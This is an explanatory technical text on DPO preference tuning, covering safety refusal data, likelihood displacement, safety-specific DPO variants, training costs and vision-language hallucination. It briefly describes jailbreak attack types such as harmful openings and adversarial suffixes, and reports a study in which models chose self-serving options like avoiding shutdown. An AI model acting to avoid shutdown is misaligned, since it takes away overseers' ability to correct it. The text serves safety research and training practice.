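Safety prompts account for 11,881 of the 200,000 DPO pairs for Olmo 3 Think (about 6%) and 26,671 of the 259,922 pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct (about 10%). The SFT stages use far more safety data, with about 86,000 examples for the 32-billion-parameter Think model and 110,000 for Instruct. The models had therefore received most of their direct training in refusal before DPO began.

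These pairs came largely from the same Qwen3 32B and 0.6B models as the rest, and most were not designed to contrast a refusal with a harmful answer. A harmful prompt can therefore yield two refusals, two harmful answers, or a pair in which the harmful answer is the preferred response.

The safety score in *Olmo 3* is the average of six benchmark scores. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, while DoAnythingNow, TrustLLM-JailbreakTrigger and WildGuard-Test use prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. XSTest mixes 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that look similar. WildJailbreak-Test has 2,000 disguised harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones in the same style. Its score averages the share of harmful prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter models, and higher is better in every row.

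| Benchmark | Think SFT | Think DPO | Think RLVR, 750 steps | Think RLVR, 2,300 steps | Instruct SFT | Instruct DPO | Instruct RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety average | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| HarmBench | 66.5 | 69.7 | 73.5 | 89.7 | 90.5 | 93.9 | 96.0 |
| DoAnythingNow | 16.7 | 15.6 | 20.2 | 54.7 | 93.6 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| TrustLLM-JailbreakTrigger | 68.3 | 69.6 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 91.3 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
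| WildGuard-Test | 86.3 | 86.5 | 89.4 | 96.9 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| XSTest | 93.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 91.8 | 93.0 | 95.1 | 93.1 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful refused | 17.6 | 17.5 | 25.6 | 71.7 | 83.5 | 51.5 | 60.5 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless answered | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 92.3 | 86.9 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

DPO hardly changed the Think model's safety average. It lowered the Instruct model's average by about 3 points, but that model's results on WildJailbreak changed more, and in opposite directions. The share of harmful prompts it refused fell from 83.5% to 51.5%, while the share of harmless prompts it answered rose from 86.9% to 99.6%. DPO evidently made the model more willing to answer disguised requests of both kinds. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often users send each kind and how much damage a harmful answer does, and the average doesn't measure either. The 7-billion-parameter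 Instruct model changed in the same direction, from 80.9% to 72.5% on the harmful prompts and from 88.1% to 96.4% on the harmless ones, yet its safety average rose slightly.

Without a reasoning trace, Qwen3 32B refuses only 25.7% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts and answers 99.3% of the harmless ones. DPO moved Olmo towards both rates, probably because Qwen3 32B wrote many of the chosen answers. This explanation is incomplete, because the training signal also depends on how Qwen3 0.6B responds to the same prompts. The same preference pairs also made the 7-billion-parameter model more sycophantic.

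The stage scores don't show what the safety pairs contributed. In a development experiment, the team removed safety prompts from a 100,000-pair mix, and the average score fell from 54.3 to 51.0. But the nine benchmarks in that average cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, instruction following and chat, so the drop doesn't show how removing the prompts affected safety.

The Think model's large gain came from longer RLVR, although the RLVR training data has no safety category. Some of the chat prompts came from the Tülu 3 SFT collection, which includes safety prompts, so the language-model judge may have rewarded some refusals. The model also became slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, answering 92.3% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, down from 99.7%.

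In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) applied the Instruct recipe to their own 6.9-billion-parameter models, using about 270,000 DPO pairs, 26,000 of them on safety. They tested whether a model acting as an AI assistant would choose a self-serving option, such as avoiding shutdown. Their baseline model did so in 45% of cases before post-training. After SFT and DPO it still did so in 34%, even with a system prompt meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless. They note that the Olmo safety data covers misuse by people, such as requests for toxic text, but not deception or power-seeking by the model. A high refusal score is therefore little evidence of whether a model would deceive people or seek power.

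### How refusal pairs can reduce refusals

DPO can lower the probability of the chosen answer, an effect called likelihood displacement. This is especially dangerous when the chosen answers are refusals. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls displacement benign if the lost probability goes to answers about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

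Each run of their simplest experiment used a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that gained included "No" and "Never".

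The cause is how a model scores tokens. A token's logit is the inner product of its vector with the model's internal state. When the chosen and rejected responses are one token each, the DPO update moves the internal state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, so whatever the two vectors have in common cancels out.

A made-up example with two-dimensional vectors shows the effect. Let "No" be (1, 1), "Never" (1, −1) and "Yes" (−1, 2), where the first coordinate stands for negation. "No" minus "Never" is (0, 2), which has no negation component. Moving the internal state by this amount changes the three logits by +2, −2 and +4. Starting probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 become about 0.70, 0.001 and 0.30. The change widens the gap between "No" and "Never", which lowers the loss, but it also makes "Yes" six times as probable.

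For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the CHES score. Let $S_c$ and $S_r$ be the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_c, S_r\rangle - \lVert S_c\rVert^2$$

A higher CHES score means that the model represents the chosen and rejected answers more similarly, and it predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. The test of this prediction used models trained on sets of 512 pairs with different scores, taken from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. Ranking the sets by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how far the chosen answer's probability fell. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the fall.

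In the refusal experiment, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, each wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to other answers, and a reward model chose between answers with the same label. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals.

DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, even though the only aim of the training was to make the models refuse. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. When Razin and colleagues trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two harmful answers, the refusal rate fell in both cases.

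Filtering the data to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them, and keeping up to 15% worked about as well. Adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the chosen answer also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. DPO on human-labelled pairs with answers from many different models caused no displacement either. Most of the pairs that the filter removed had two answers of the same type, so a developer could probably get much of the benefit by using just a refusal classifier to discard pairs in which both answers refuse or both comply.

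Displacement may also have contributed to the drop in the Olmo 3 Instruct model's refusals, since its recipe allows pairs in which both responses are refusals. But the model's HarmBench score rose, which is evidence against a general collapse of refusals. Comparing the probabilities of the chosen refusals before and after DPO would help show whether displacement contributed.

### Safety-specific versions of DPO

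Several DPO variants change the pairs or the loss to suit safety, and SafeDPO, from LG AI Research, changes both. According to *Suan* (2026), each pair has two extra labels showing whether each answer is safe. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them, so a safe answer is always preferred to an unsafe one. If both are safe, it keeps the original preference, so the data can still favour a helpful answer over a needless refusal.

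For pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, SafeDPO also adds a safety margin $\delta$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\,\Delta(y_c) - \beta\,\Delta(y_r) - \delta\right)$$

With a margin of $\delta = 2$, a pair whose implicit rewards differ by 2 still has a gradient weight of 0.5, compared with 0.12 without the margin, so it keeps influencing training for longer. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem of maximizing helpfulness under a safety constraint and derives an equivalent objective that needs no separate reward or cost model. *BSO* (2026) notes that the margin is a heuristic addition and does not follow from that objective.

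According to Papernotes' summary of the *SafeDPO* paper, the method made 96.87% of answers harmless on a standard safety dataset and trained 25 times faster than Safe RLHF, a reinforcement-learning method with separate models for helpfulness and harm. These results make it attractive for small teams. But the loss still depends only on the gap between preferred and rejected answers, so SafeDPO doesn't by itself prevent likelihood displacement, and a larger margin could make that problem worse.

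*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) proposes another approach, POET, which puts more emphasis on the opening tokens, where a refusal and a harmful answer usually diverge. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with POET answered 82.1% of 500 harmful instructions safely, compared with 45.2% with ordinary DPO. The test contains no harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

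Models that learn to refuse mainly at the start of an answer have a known weakness. If an attacker gets the model to begin with harmful text, it is already past the point where it learned to refuse. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, found that DPO mostly changed the first few tokens of an answer and made the model less likely than the original to refuse after a harmful opening.

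Their alternative, DOOR, replaces the single gap with two separate goals. If $y_s$ is the refusal and $y_h$ the harmful answer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x, y_{h,<k}) - \frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\left(-\beta\,\Delta(y_h)\right)$$

The first term is an imitation loss, like the one some developers add to DPO. It trains the model to refuse even after a random number of opening tokens from a harmful answer. The second term makes the harmful answer less probable than it was under the reference model.

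A second version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most in a refusal, such as "cannot". It uses DPO to identify these tokens, by comparing each token's probability under a DPO-trained model with its probability under the reference model. Zhao and colleagues trained all the models on the same kind of safety data, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve general ability. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B. The first three columns show the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

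| Method | Harmful opening | Adversarial suffix | Several turns | HellaSwag accuracy | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 30.7 | 52.1 | 57.7 | 40.9 |
| SFT on refusals | 7.1 | 14.3 | 51.1 | 56.4 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 52.1 | 56.4 | 45.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 48.9 | 56.5 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 44.7 | 57.3 | 44.0 |

DPO did much worse than the other methods when the answer began harmfully. But plain SFT on refusals achieved most of DOOR's improvement in that case, so the main lesson may be to imitate refusals directly, including refusals that interrupt a harmful answer. DOOR's second term seems to help more against adversarial suffixes, which are strings added to a prompt to make the model comply. None of the methods did much against attacks spread over several turns, which were absent from the training data. On Gemma-2-2B, the other model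 in the study, 44.6% of those attacks succeeded against DPO, compared with 50.5% for SFT and 52.5% for DOOR. But DPO also lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, from 53.6% to 47.8%.

The last column is harder to interpret because it may cover all 450 XSTest prompts, 200 of which are unsafe. Zhao and colleagues describe it as the rate at which models refuse harmless questions, and conclude that DPO causes more over-refusal. But a model that refused only the unsafe prompts would refuse 44% of the full set, and all the rates in the column are close to that. If the figures do cover every prompt, DPO's 45.6% does not indicate a serious problem. Separate rates for the safe and unsafe prompts would resolve the question.

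Liu and colleagues describe a preference dataset that also teaches a model to backtrack, which means recognizing that the answer it is giving is unsafe and reversing it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) address overfitting in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*. They argue that a model often learns one answer in a pair better than the other, and they adjust the strength of the update on each answer to compensate.

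### Reasoning about rules and rewarding safe answers

A preference pair shows which answer is better but not why. The model has to infer the rule from many examples, and may instead learn a surface cue, such as an alarming word, that fails when someone phrases a harmful request innocently. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) argue from causal experiments that models often learn such cues and refuse without working out what makes a request harmful.

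Deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. In the lock example, the model would identify that the user wants to enter someone else's home without permission, find the relevant rule and decline. In the frozen-process example, it would find no rule against helping. This reasoning helps the model handle new wordings and could reduce both harmful answers and needless refusals. However, it makes each answer longer, and the developer needs good reasoning examples or a judge that can evaluate them. Hu and colleagues combine the approach with preference tuning by pairing safety reasoning with a weighted form of DPO.

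Reasoning at length does not by itself make a model refuse harmful requests. After SFT, Olmo 3 Think 32B had a safety average of 64.8, while the Instruct model, which answers without a reasoning trace, had 92.1. On DoAnythingNow, the scores were 16.7 and 93.6. The two models learned from different answers, so the traces may not be the cause of the gap.

Reinforcement learning on safety rewards can correct the problem if training on refusals starts to make harmful answers more probable, as in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. An online method would soon sample some of those answers, and the safety reward would lower their probability. But the judge that supplies the reward must not give high scores to a model that refuses everything.

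The reward also needs careful design. A common approach maximizes helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below a limit. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in this approach called safety compensation, in which very cautious answers to some prompts offset harmful answers to others. Suppose that scores above zero are harmful, and that a model's answers to two prompts score −3 and +2. The average is −0.5, so the model meets the limit although one of its answers is harmful. Counting only the scores above zero fixes this, because the −3 no longer offsets the +2.

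## Small models and small budgets

Reinforcement learning can fix several of DPO's weaknesses, but a small team may not be able to afford it. A DPO run on a model of up to 8 billion parameters takes hours on one eight-GPU machine, and anyone can download the preference pairs. DPO is much cheaper, although published comparisons rarely use the same model and task for both methods. It also doesn't always improve a small model.

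### Where the savings come from

DPO saves compute mainly because the model doesn't generate answers during training. Generating 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 sequential passes, because each token depends on the ones before it. Learning from a stored answer of the same length takes only one pass, because all the tokens are already known and can be processed in parallel. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) formally derives the compute requirements. Each training step of PPO and GRPO includes sequential generation, while a DPO step does not, so DPO needs about as much compute as SFT on the same text. However, DPO cannot explore behaviour outside its dataset.

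A training pass takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and the reference model's pass adds two more. If the reference probabilities are computed in advance, the reference model doesn't have to stay in memory during training, which saves about 16 GB for 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each. Only one number per answer has to be stored, and a developer who tries eight learning rates on the same pairs can run the reference passes once instead of eight times.

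Adapters reduce memory further. Zeng and Huang (2026), in *StatLLaMA*, used the most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), to train a 3-billion-parameter model for statistics. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction:

$$W' = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The constant α scales the correction. For a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix and a rank $r$ of 16, $B$ and $A$ together have 98,304 entries, about 1% of the 9.4 million in $W_0$. Full training with a standard optimizer takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 48 GB for this model before counting intermediate results. Zeng and Huang loaded the frozen weights at 4 bits each, which takes about 1.5 GB.

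LoRA suits DPO particularly well because switching the adapter off gives the reference model without a second copy. The adapter's $B$ matrix starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the frozen one. The frozen weights must already include the SFT changes for them to serve as the reference. Reinforcement learning can also use adapters to save memory, but it still has to generate responses during training.

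### The cost in GPU-hours

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, timed DPO on about 270,000 public Tülu 3 pairs, using a machine with eight A100 GPUs. They list 11 "GPU hours" for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But they estimate that the run took $10.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, which would take one A100 over nine hours at its theoretical peak speed. Real training runs well below that speed, so the 11 hours almost certainly refer to the whole machine, which makes the total 88 GPU-hours. The table applies the same correction to their smaller models.

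*Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) reports reinforcement learning runs with GRPO on eight H100 GPUs that took about two days for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and five days for the 8-billion-parameter version. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports runs that used somewhat less compute.

| Training run | Method | GPU | GPU-hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | DPO | A100 | 24 | Djuhera and colleagues |
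| Instella 3B | DPO | A100 | 56 | Djuhera and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | A100 | 88 | Djuhera and colleagues |
| Qwen3 4B | GRPO | H100 | 384 | *Cost-Aware Learning* |
| Qwen3 8B | GRPO | H100 | 960 | *Cost-Aware Learning* |
| Four models of 7B–8B | Reinforcement learning | H200 | 240–288 | *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | DPO | H100 | at most 1,150 | *Olmo 3* |
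| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, extension | RLVR | H100 | 113,000 | *Olmo 3* |

At 7 to 8 billion parameters, reinforcement learning took roughly 3 to 11 times as many GPU-hours as DPO, even though it ran on faster GPUs. This ratio is rough because the tasks and answer lengths differ and nobody trained the same model with both methods. Long reasoning traces widen the gap because they take longer to generate. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo reinforcement learning run, the Allen Institute used 20 nodes of eight GPUs to generate answers and 8 nodes to update the model. At that split, generation accounts for about 80,000 of the 113,000 GPU-hours.

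DPO also takes more compute in practice than a single run does, since finding good settings takes many runs. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports 9,326 H100 GPU-hours for its experiments on five Qwen3 models, excluding SFT and failed jobs. For the 14-billion-parameter model, training took 2,809 GPU-hours and evaluation took 614, while for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, training took 234 and evaluation took 410. Evaluation can take more compute than training for very small models because benchmarks require the model to write answers.

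### Reusing public preference pairs

These DPO figures don't include making the preference pairs. The GPT-4o rankings for Tülu 3 alone cost about $10,000, so a small team saves a lot by reusing someone else's data, but the choice of dataset matters. Djuhera and colleagues trained eight SFT models on each of five public datasets, keeping each model's settings the same across datasets, and averaged the results over 14 benchmarks. The table shows results for three of these datasets and for UltraMix, a mixture they built from all five.

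| SFT model | Before DPO | Tülu 3 pairs | HelpSteer | Code-Preference-Pairs | UltraMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 54.0 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.6 | 59.6 | 57.0 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| Apertus 8B | 44.9 | 47.7 | 45.4 | 45.1 | 49.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 46.5 | 50.0 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 46.6 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 45.9 | 52.0 |
| Instella 3B | 43.5 | 45.6 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
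| SmolLM2 1.7B | 34.0 | 35.3 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 36.6 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 33.3 | 37.6 | 35.0 | 35.3 | 38.7 |

The Tülu 3 pairs were the best of the five original datasets for every model, with gains of 1.3 to 4.3 points. HelpSteer had little effect, probably because its chosen and rejected answers are often nearly equal in quality. Code-Preference-Pairs shows the risk of narrow data. It raised the Llama model's score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 57.9 to 70.7, but lowered it on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1. HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs both lowered the average for the two SmolLM models, so using a free dataset can be worse than skipping DPO.

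Public labels are also noisy. An independent reward model agreed with the recorded preference in only 70–80% of pairs in the four general datasets. Removing the Tülu 3 pairs on which it disagreed raised the Llama average from 54.0 to 54.9 and the Qwen average from 59.6 to 60.5. But this filter alone didn't make up for a poor mixture, since the Llama model averaged 51.7 on a filtered mixture of all five datasets, below the 54.0 it reached on the unfiltered Tülu 3 pairs.

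UltraMix also selects for clear prompts and a balance of tasks. It has about 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than the Tülu 3 data, and models trained on it scored 1.1 to 2.5 points higher. Since 81% of its pairs come from Tülu 3, it is mostly a cleaned version of one dataset. Its lead may be somewhat inflated, because Djuhera and colleagues added pairs for the skills on which the first version had scored poorly, then tested the result on the same benchmarks. That first version, with 170,000 pairs, beat the Tülu 3 data by only 0.2 points on Llama and scored lower on both SmolLM models.

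Training the Llama model on UltraMix saved about 24 GPU-hours. Labelling the original datasets with a 70-billion-parameter judge would probably take more GPU-hours than that, so the curation mainly benefits later teams, who can download the finished labels.

### LFM2 and its general loss

Liquid AI built LFM2, a family of text models with 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters, to run on phones and laptops. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes three post-training stages, none of which is reinforcement learning: SFT, preference tuning and model merging. Liquid AI chose offline preference losses partly because they let it try new versions quickly.

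Liquid AI built the preference data from about a million conversations. For each one, the SFT model wrote five new answers, which joined the one or two already in the source dataset. A panel of language models scored them all, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected answers in a pair. Ties were broken in favor of the SFT model's own answers. For instruction following, Liquid AI improved the chosen answers with contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR), in which another model edits an answer so that the pair isolates what the edit improved. Filtering left about 700,000 pairs.

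This process still requires about 5 million sampled answers, but Liquid AI could generate them in bulk before training and reuse them in every later experiment. When a source conversation came with only one answer, the model itself generated at least one answer in the pair, before any revision. Tang and colleagues found that offline training improved most reliably under that condition.

The loss combines two ways of comparing the answers. Let $u_c = \beta\Delta(y_c)/|y_c|$ and $u_r = \beta\Delta(y_r)/|y_r|$ be the length-normalized implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. For one pair, the loss is

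$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[\omega\, f(u_c - u_r - m) + \lambda\, g\big(\sigma(u_c) - \sigma(u_r)\big)\right]$$

The first term depends only on the gap between the rewards, with $m$ as an optional margin. The second also depends on where each reward lies relative to zero. A reward of zero means training has not changed the answer's probability. The weights ω and λ set the strength of each term.

With $\omega = 1$, $f = \log\sigma$, $m = 0$ and $\lambda = 0$, the formula becomes length-normalized DPO. With $\omega = 0$, $\lambda = 1$ and $g(x) = x$, it becomes a length-normalized version of APO-zero:

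$$\mathcal{L} = \sigma(u_r) - \sigma(u_c)$$

APO-zero belongs to anchored preference optimization, a family of losses that also control whether each answer's own probability rises or falls. Suppose both answers have become less probable, with rewards of $u_c = -0.5$ for the chosen answer and $u_r = -1.5$ for the rejected one. DPO pushes the chosen reward up and the rejected one down with the same weight, 0.27. APO-zero gives each reward a weight of $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, which is 0.24 for the chosen answer and 0.15 for the rejected one, so more of the update goes into restoring the chosen answer's probability. But the weight falls to 0.02 at a reward of −4, so APO-zero does little for a chosen answer that has become very improbable.

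The two terms can also be used together, as in Liquid AI's example of $\omega = 1$, $m = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, where the second term helps keep the answers' probabilities from drifting.

The reference settings are β = 5, a peak learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-7}$, batches of 2,048 pairs and two passes through the data, or about 680 updates. The context limit of 1,024 tokens keeps memory use low and suits short replies on a phone, but it rules out long reasoning traces. The 2.6-billion-parameter model scored 79.6% on IFEval and 82.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These scores reflect the whole pipeline, so they don't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

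### Limite 1B and the effect of the token limit

A much smaller reasoning model was also trained on Olmo 3's public pairs. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model that reached 94.0% on AIME 2026. Post-training began with distillation from 5.5 million solutions by VibeThinker-3B, in which the student learned to match the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position. A short DPO stage followed, then three reinforcement-learning runs, with two short rounds of SFT between the second and third.

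The DPO stage used the mathematics pairs from Olmo 3 Think. It made one pass over 17,920 pairs, in 140 updates of 128 pairs each. The loss was length-normalized DPO with β = 5. Even if every answer had filled the 65,536-token context, the stage would have processed about 2.3 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the 26 billion used in distillation.

Prignano and colleagues tested each stage with two context limits. The table gives accuracy after distillation, DPO and the first reinforcement-learning run (RL).

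| Benchmark | Distilled, 65K | DPO, 65K | RL, 65K | Distilled, 131K | DPO, 131K | RL, 131K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 85.6 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 85.4 |
| AIME 2026 | 81.7 | 83.5 | 87.5 | 81.8 | 91.3 | 88.5 |
| HMMT Feb. 2025 | 70.4 | 76.2 | 80.7 | 72.4 | 81.8 | 82.0 |
| HMMT Feb. 2026 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 73.0 | 66.5 | 74.2 | 72.2 |
| Apex Shortlist | 23.3 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 25.3 | 34.5 | 35.2 |
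| BeyondAIME | 57.2 | 52.3 | 65.3 | 59.4 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| ArXivMath | 20.1 | 15.4 | 25.1 | 20.5 | 24.7 | 26.1 |
| Mean | 56.3 | 56.0 | 64.4 | 57.9 | 65.7 | 65.1 |

At the shorter limit, DPO appears to have had no effect on average, while reinforcement learning added 8.4 points. At the longer limit, DPO added 7.8 points and reinforcement learning slightly lowered the mean. Answer length explains the difference. DPO made answers 19–59% longer, so more of them probably hit the shorter limit before reaching a result. The first reinforcement-learning run, which capped answers at 61,440 tokens, then cut their length by 35–48% with little loss of accuracy. The two evaluations also differed in how many requests the servers handled at once, but that is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

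Prignano and colleagues normalized the loss so that it would not favour longer or shorter answers, but answers still got longer after training. The likely cause is a difference in length or reasoning style between the two Qwen3 models that wrote the preference pairs. This supports the suspicion that training on Olmo 3's preference pairs partly teaches a model to reason for longer.

This comparison measures the change from one checkpoint to the next but doesn't isolate DPO's effect on the finished model, because every reinforcement-learning run descends from the DPO checkpoint. A run started from the distilled model might have reached the same accuracy, perhaps after more updates. Prignano and colleagues also didn't try SFT on the chosen answers alone, which would have shown whether the rejected ones mattered. Still, the DPO stage required no new answers, whereas the first reinforcement-learning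 run needed roughly 63,000, at 5,632 for every 19 updates.

### StatLLaMA's move from GRPO to DPO

Zeng and Huang wanted to make a small model better at statistics without reducing its general ability. They began with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, tried several SFT mixtures, then tuned the resulting models with GRPO or DPO. They used Google's Gemini to write DPO pairs with a clear difference in quality. They tested the models on GSM8K, ARC and multiple-choice questions from AP Statistics, a US secondary-school course.

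| Model | GSM8K | AP Statistics | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 64.4 | 37.6 | 43.6 |
| SFT version 2 | 58.5 | 39.7 | 40.4 |
| SFT version 2 + GRPO, three settings | 54.0–57.2 | 40.1–40.4 | 35.3–39.9 |
| SFT version 2 + DPO | 57.9 | 40.1 | 40.3 |
| SFT version 3.4 | 54.6 | 41.1 | 40.6 |
| SFT version 3.4 + DPO | 59.0 | 41.5 | 41.8 |

Zeng and Huang conclude that DPO was more stable than GRPO and consistently better, but their evidence that it was better is weak. They trained only SFT version 2 with both methods, and there DPO did less harm than GRPO but brought almost no benefit. DPO's clear gains came on versions 3.3 and 3.4, which they never trained with GRPO. The AP Statistics scores fit a test of 287 questions, so DPO's gain of 0.35 points on version 3.4 amounts to one more right answer.

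DPO recovered some, but not all, of the general ability that SFT had damaged. The best DPO model scored 3.8 points higher than the original Instruct model on AP Statistics, but remained 5.5 points below it on GSM8K and 1.8 points below it on ARC. One full pass of further fine-tuning lowered all three scores, so the final recipe used only 150 steps.

In two other pipelines, Zeng and Huang started from the pretrained Llama model instead of the Instruct version. DPO lowered the GSM8K score from 33.9 to 27.9 in the first and from 36.5 to 27.0 in the second. They suspect that the first model followed instructions too poorly to learn from the difference between preferred and rejected answers. The second had general instruction tuning, but they think its knowledge was still too poorly integrated for preference tuning to be stable. This fits the view that offline pairs work best on behaviour a model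 already has. For a team with one GPU and little data, starting from a good public instruct model may matter more than the choice between DPO and GRPO.

### When reinforcement learning or distillation costs less

DPO is cheapest when suitable preference pairs already exist. Otherwise, a team must pay to sample answers and usually to judge them, and reinforcement learning with a simple checker may teach the same skill for less, especially if answers are short and the model generates quickly.

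Mellum 2, a coding model from JetBrains, fits this case. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev et al., 2026) describes RLVR on mathematics and executable coding tasks directly after SFT. The model has 12 billion parameters but uses only 2.5 billion for each token. Most of its attention layers look back only 1,024 tokens, and an extra prediction head can draft upcoming tokens to speed up generation. JetBrains chose this design to serve programmers cheaply, but most of these features should also lower the cost of sampling answers for reinforcement learning. Limite, by contrast, has only a billion parameters but spreads them over 48 layers, which makes each token slow to produce.

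Developers can also save money by updating the model more often on each batch of answers. Prignano and colleagues averaged 19 updates per batch in their first run, with learning rates at least ten times the usual. Accuracy rose quickly, but the reward eventually collapsed and they had to go back to an earlier checkpoint. Reinforcement learning done this way therefore needs close monitoring, and a few failed runs can use up the savings.

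Distillation is the better use of a limited budget when a small model lacks an ability that a stronger model has. Limite's teacher had only 3 billion parameters, so its solutions took fairly little compute to produce, and no judge had to compare answers. Larger teachers require more compute. Matching token probabilities also requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which many commercial services restrict, and is simplest when both models use the same tokenizer. On-policy distillation requires additional compute to sample from the student, as does the online DPO that Mistral used for Ministral 3.

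Reinforcement learning for tone, brevity or helpfulness needs a reward model or a judge to score every sample, so a few hours of DPO on public preference pairs is usually the cheapest first attempt. The SFT checkpoint is worth keeping for comparison, because DPO on the wrong dataset made some of the smallest models worse.

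## Vision-language models that answer in text

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. A vision encoder converts the image into a sequence of vectors, which a language model processes together with the question. The DPO formula needs no change because the image is part of the prompt. Models that generate images or speech need other versions of the loss. Developers first used preference pairs to stop vision-language models from describing things that weren't in the picture. From late 2024, some also used such pairs to improve reasoning about charts, diagrams and geometry problems.

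### Answers that sound right but don't match the image

A vision-language model may describe a photograph of a kettle and two cups on a kitchen counter and also mention a toaster that isn't there. Researchers call this kind of error a hallucination. The toaster is plausible because many kitchens have one. The language model has learned from text which things tend to occur together, and it can rely on that knowledge when it should rely on the image. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate reference descriptions, so the training data never labels the toaster as a mistake.

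The most direct way to make a pair is to correct a false description. A person or a stronger model deletes the invented object, and the corrected text becomes the chosen answer. The two answers are then nearly identical, so the DPO update concentrates on the error. RLHF-V, a method based on human corrections, cut the share of descriptions with invented objects from 46.3% to 12.2% for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, according to figures collected in *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). It also lowered the share of real objects that the model mentioned, from 51.0% to 46.1% on a separate test, so part of the improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects.

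Human correction is slow, so RLAIF-V uses a model to check the answers. It splits each answer into claims, such as "there is a kettle" and "there is a toaster", and checks each claim against the image. An answer with fewer false claims can then serve as the chosen answer in a preference pair.

Other methods produce the rejected answer by changing or removing the image. POVID, STIC and SeVa have the model answer from a corrupted image. *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces DropoutNTP, which keeps the first half of an answer that the model wrote with the image, then has the model finish it without the image. The original is the chosen answer and the new version is the rejected one. Only the second half, where the two differ, contributes to the DPO update.

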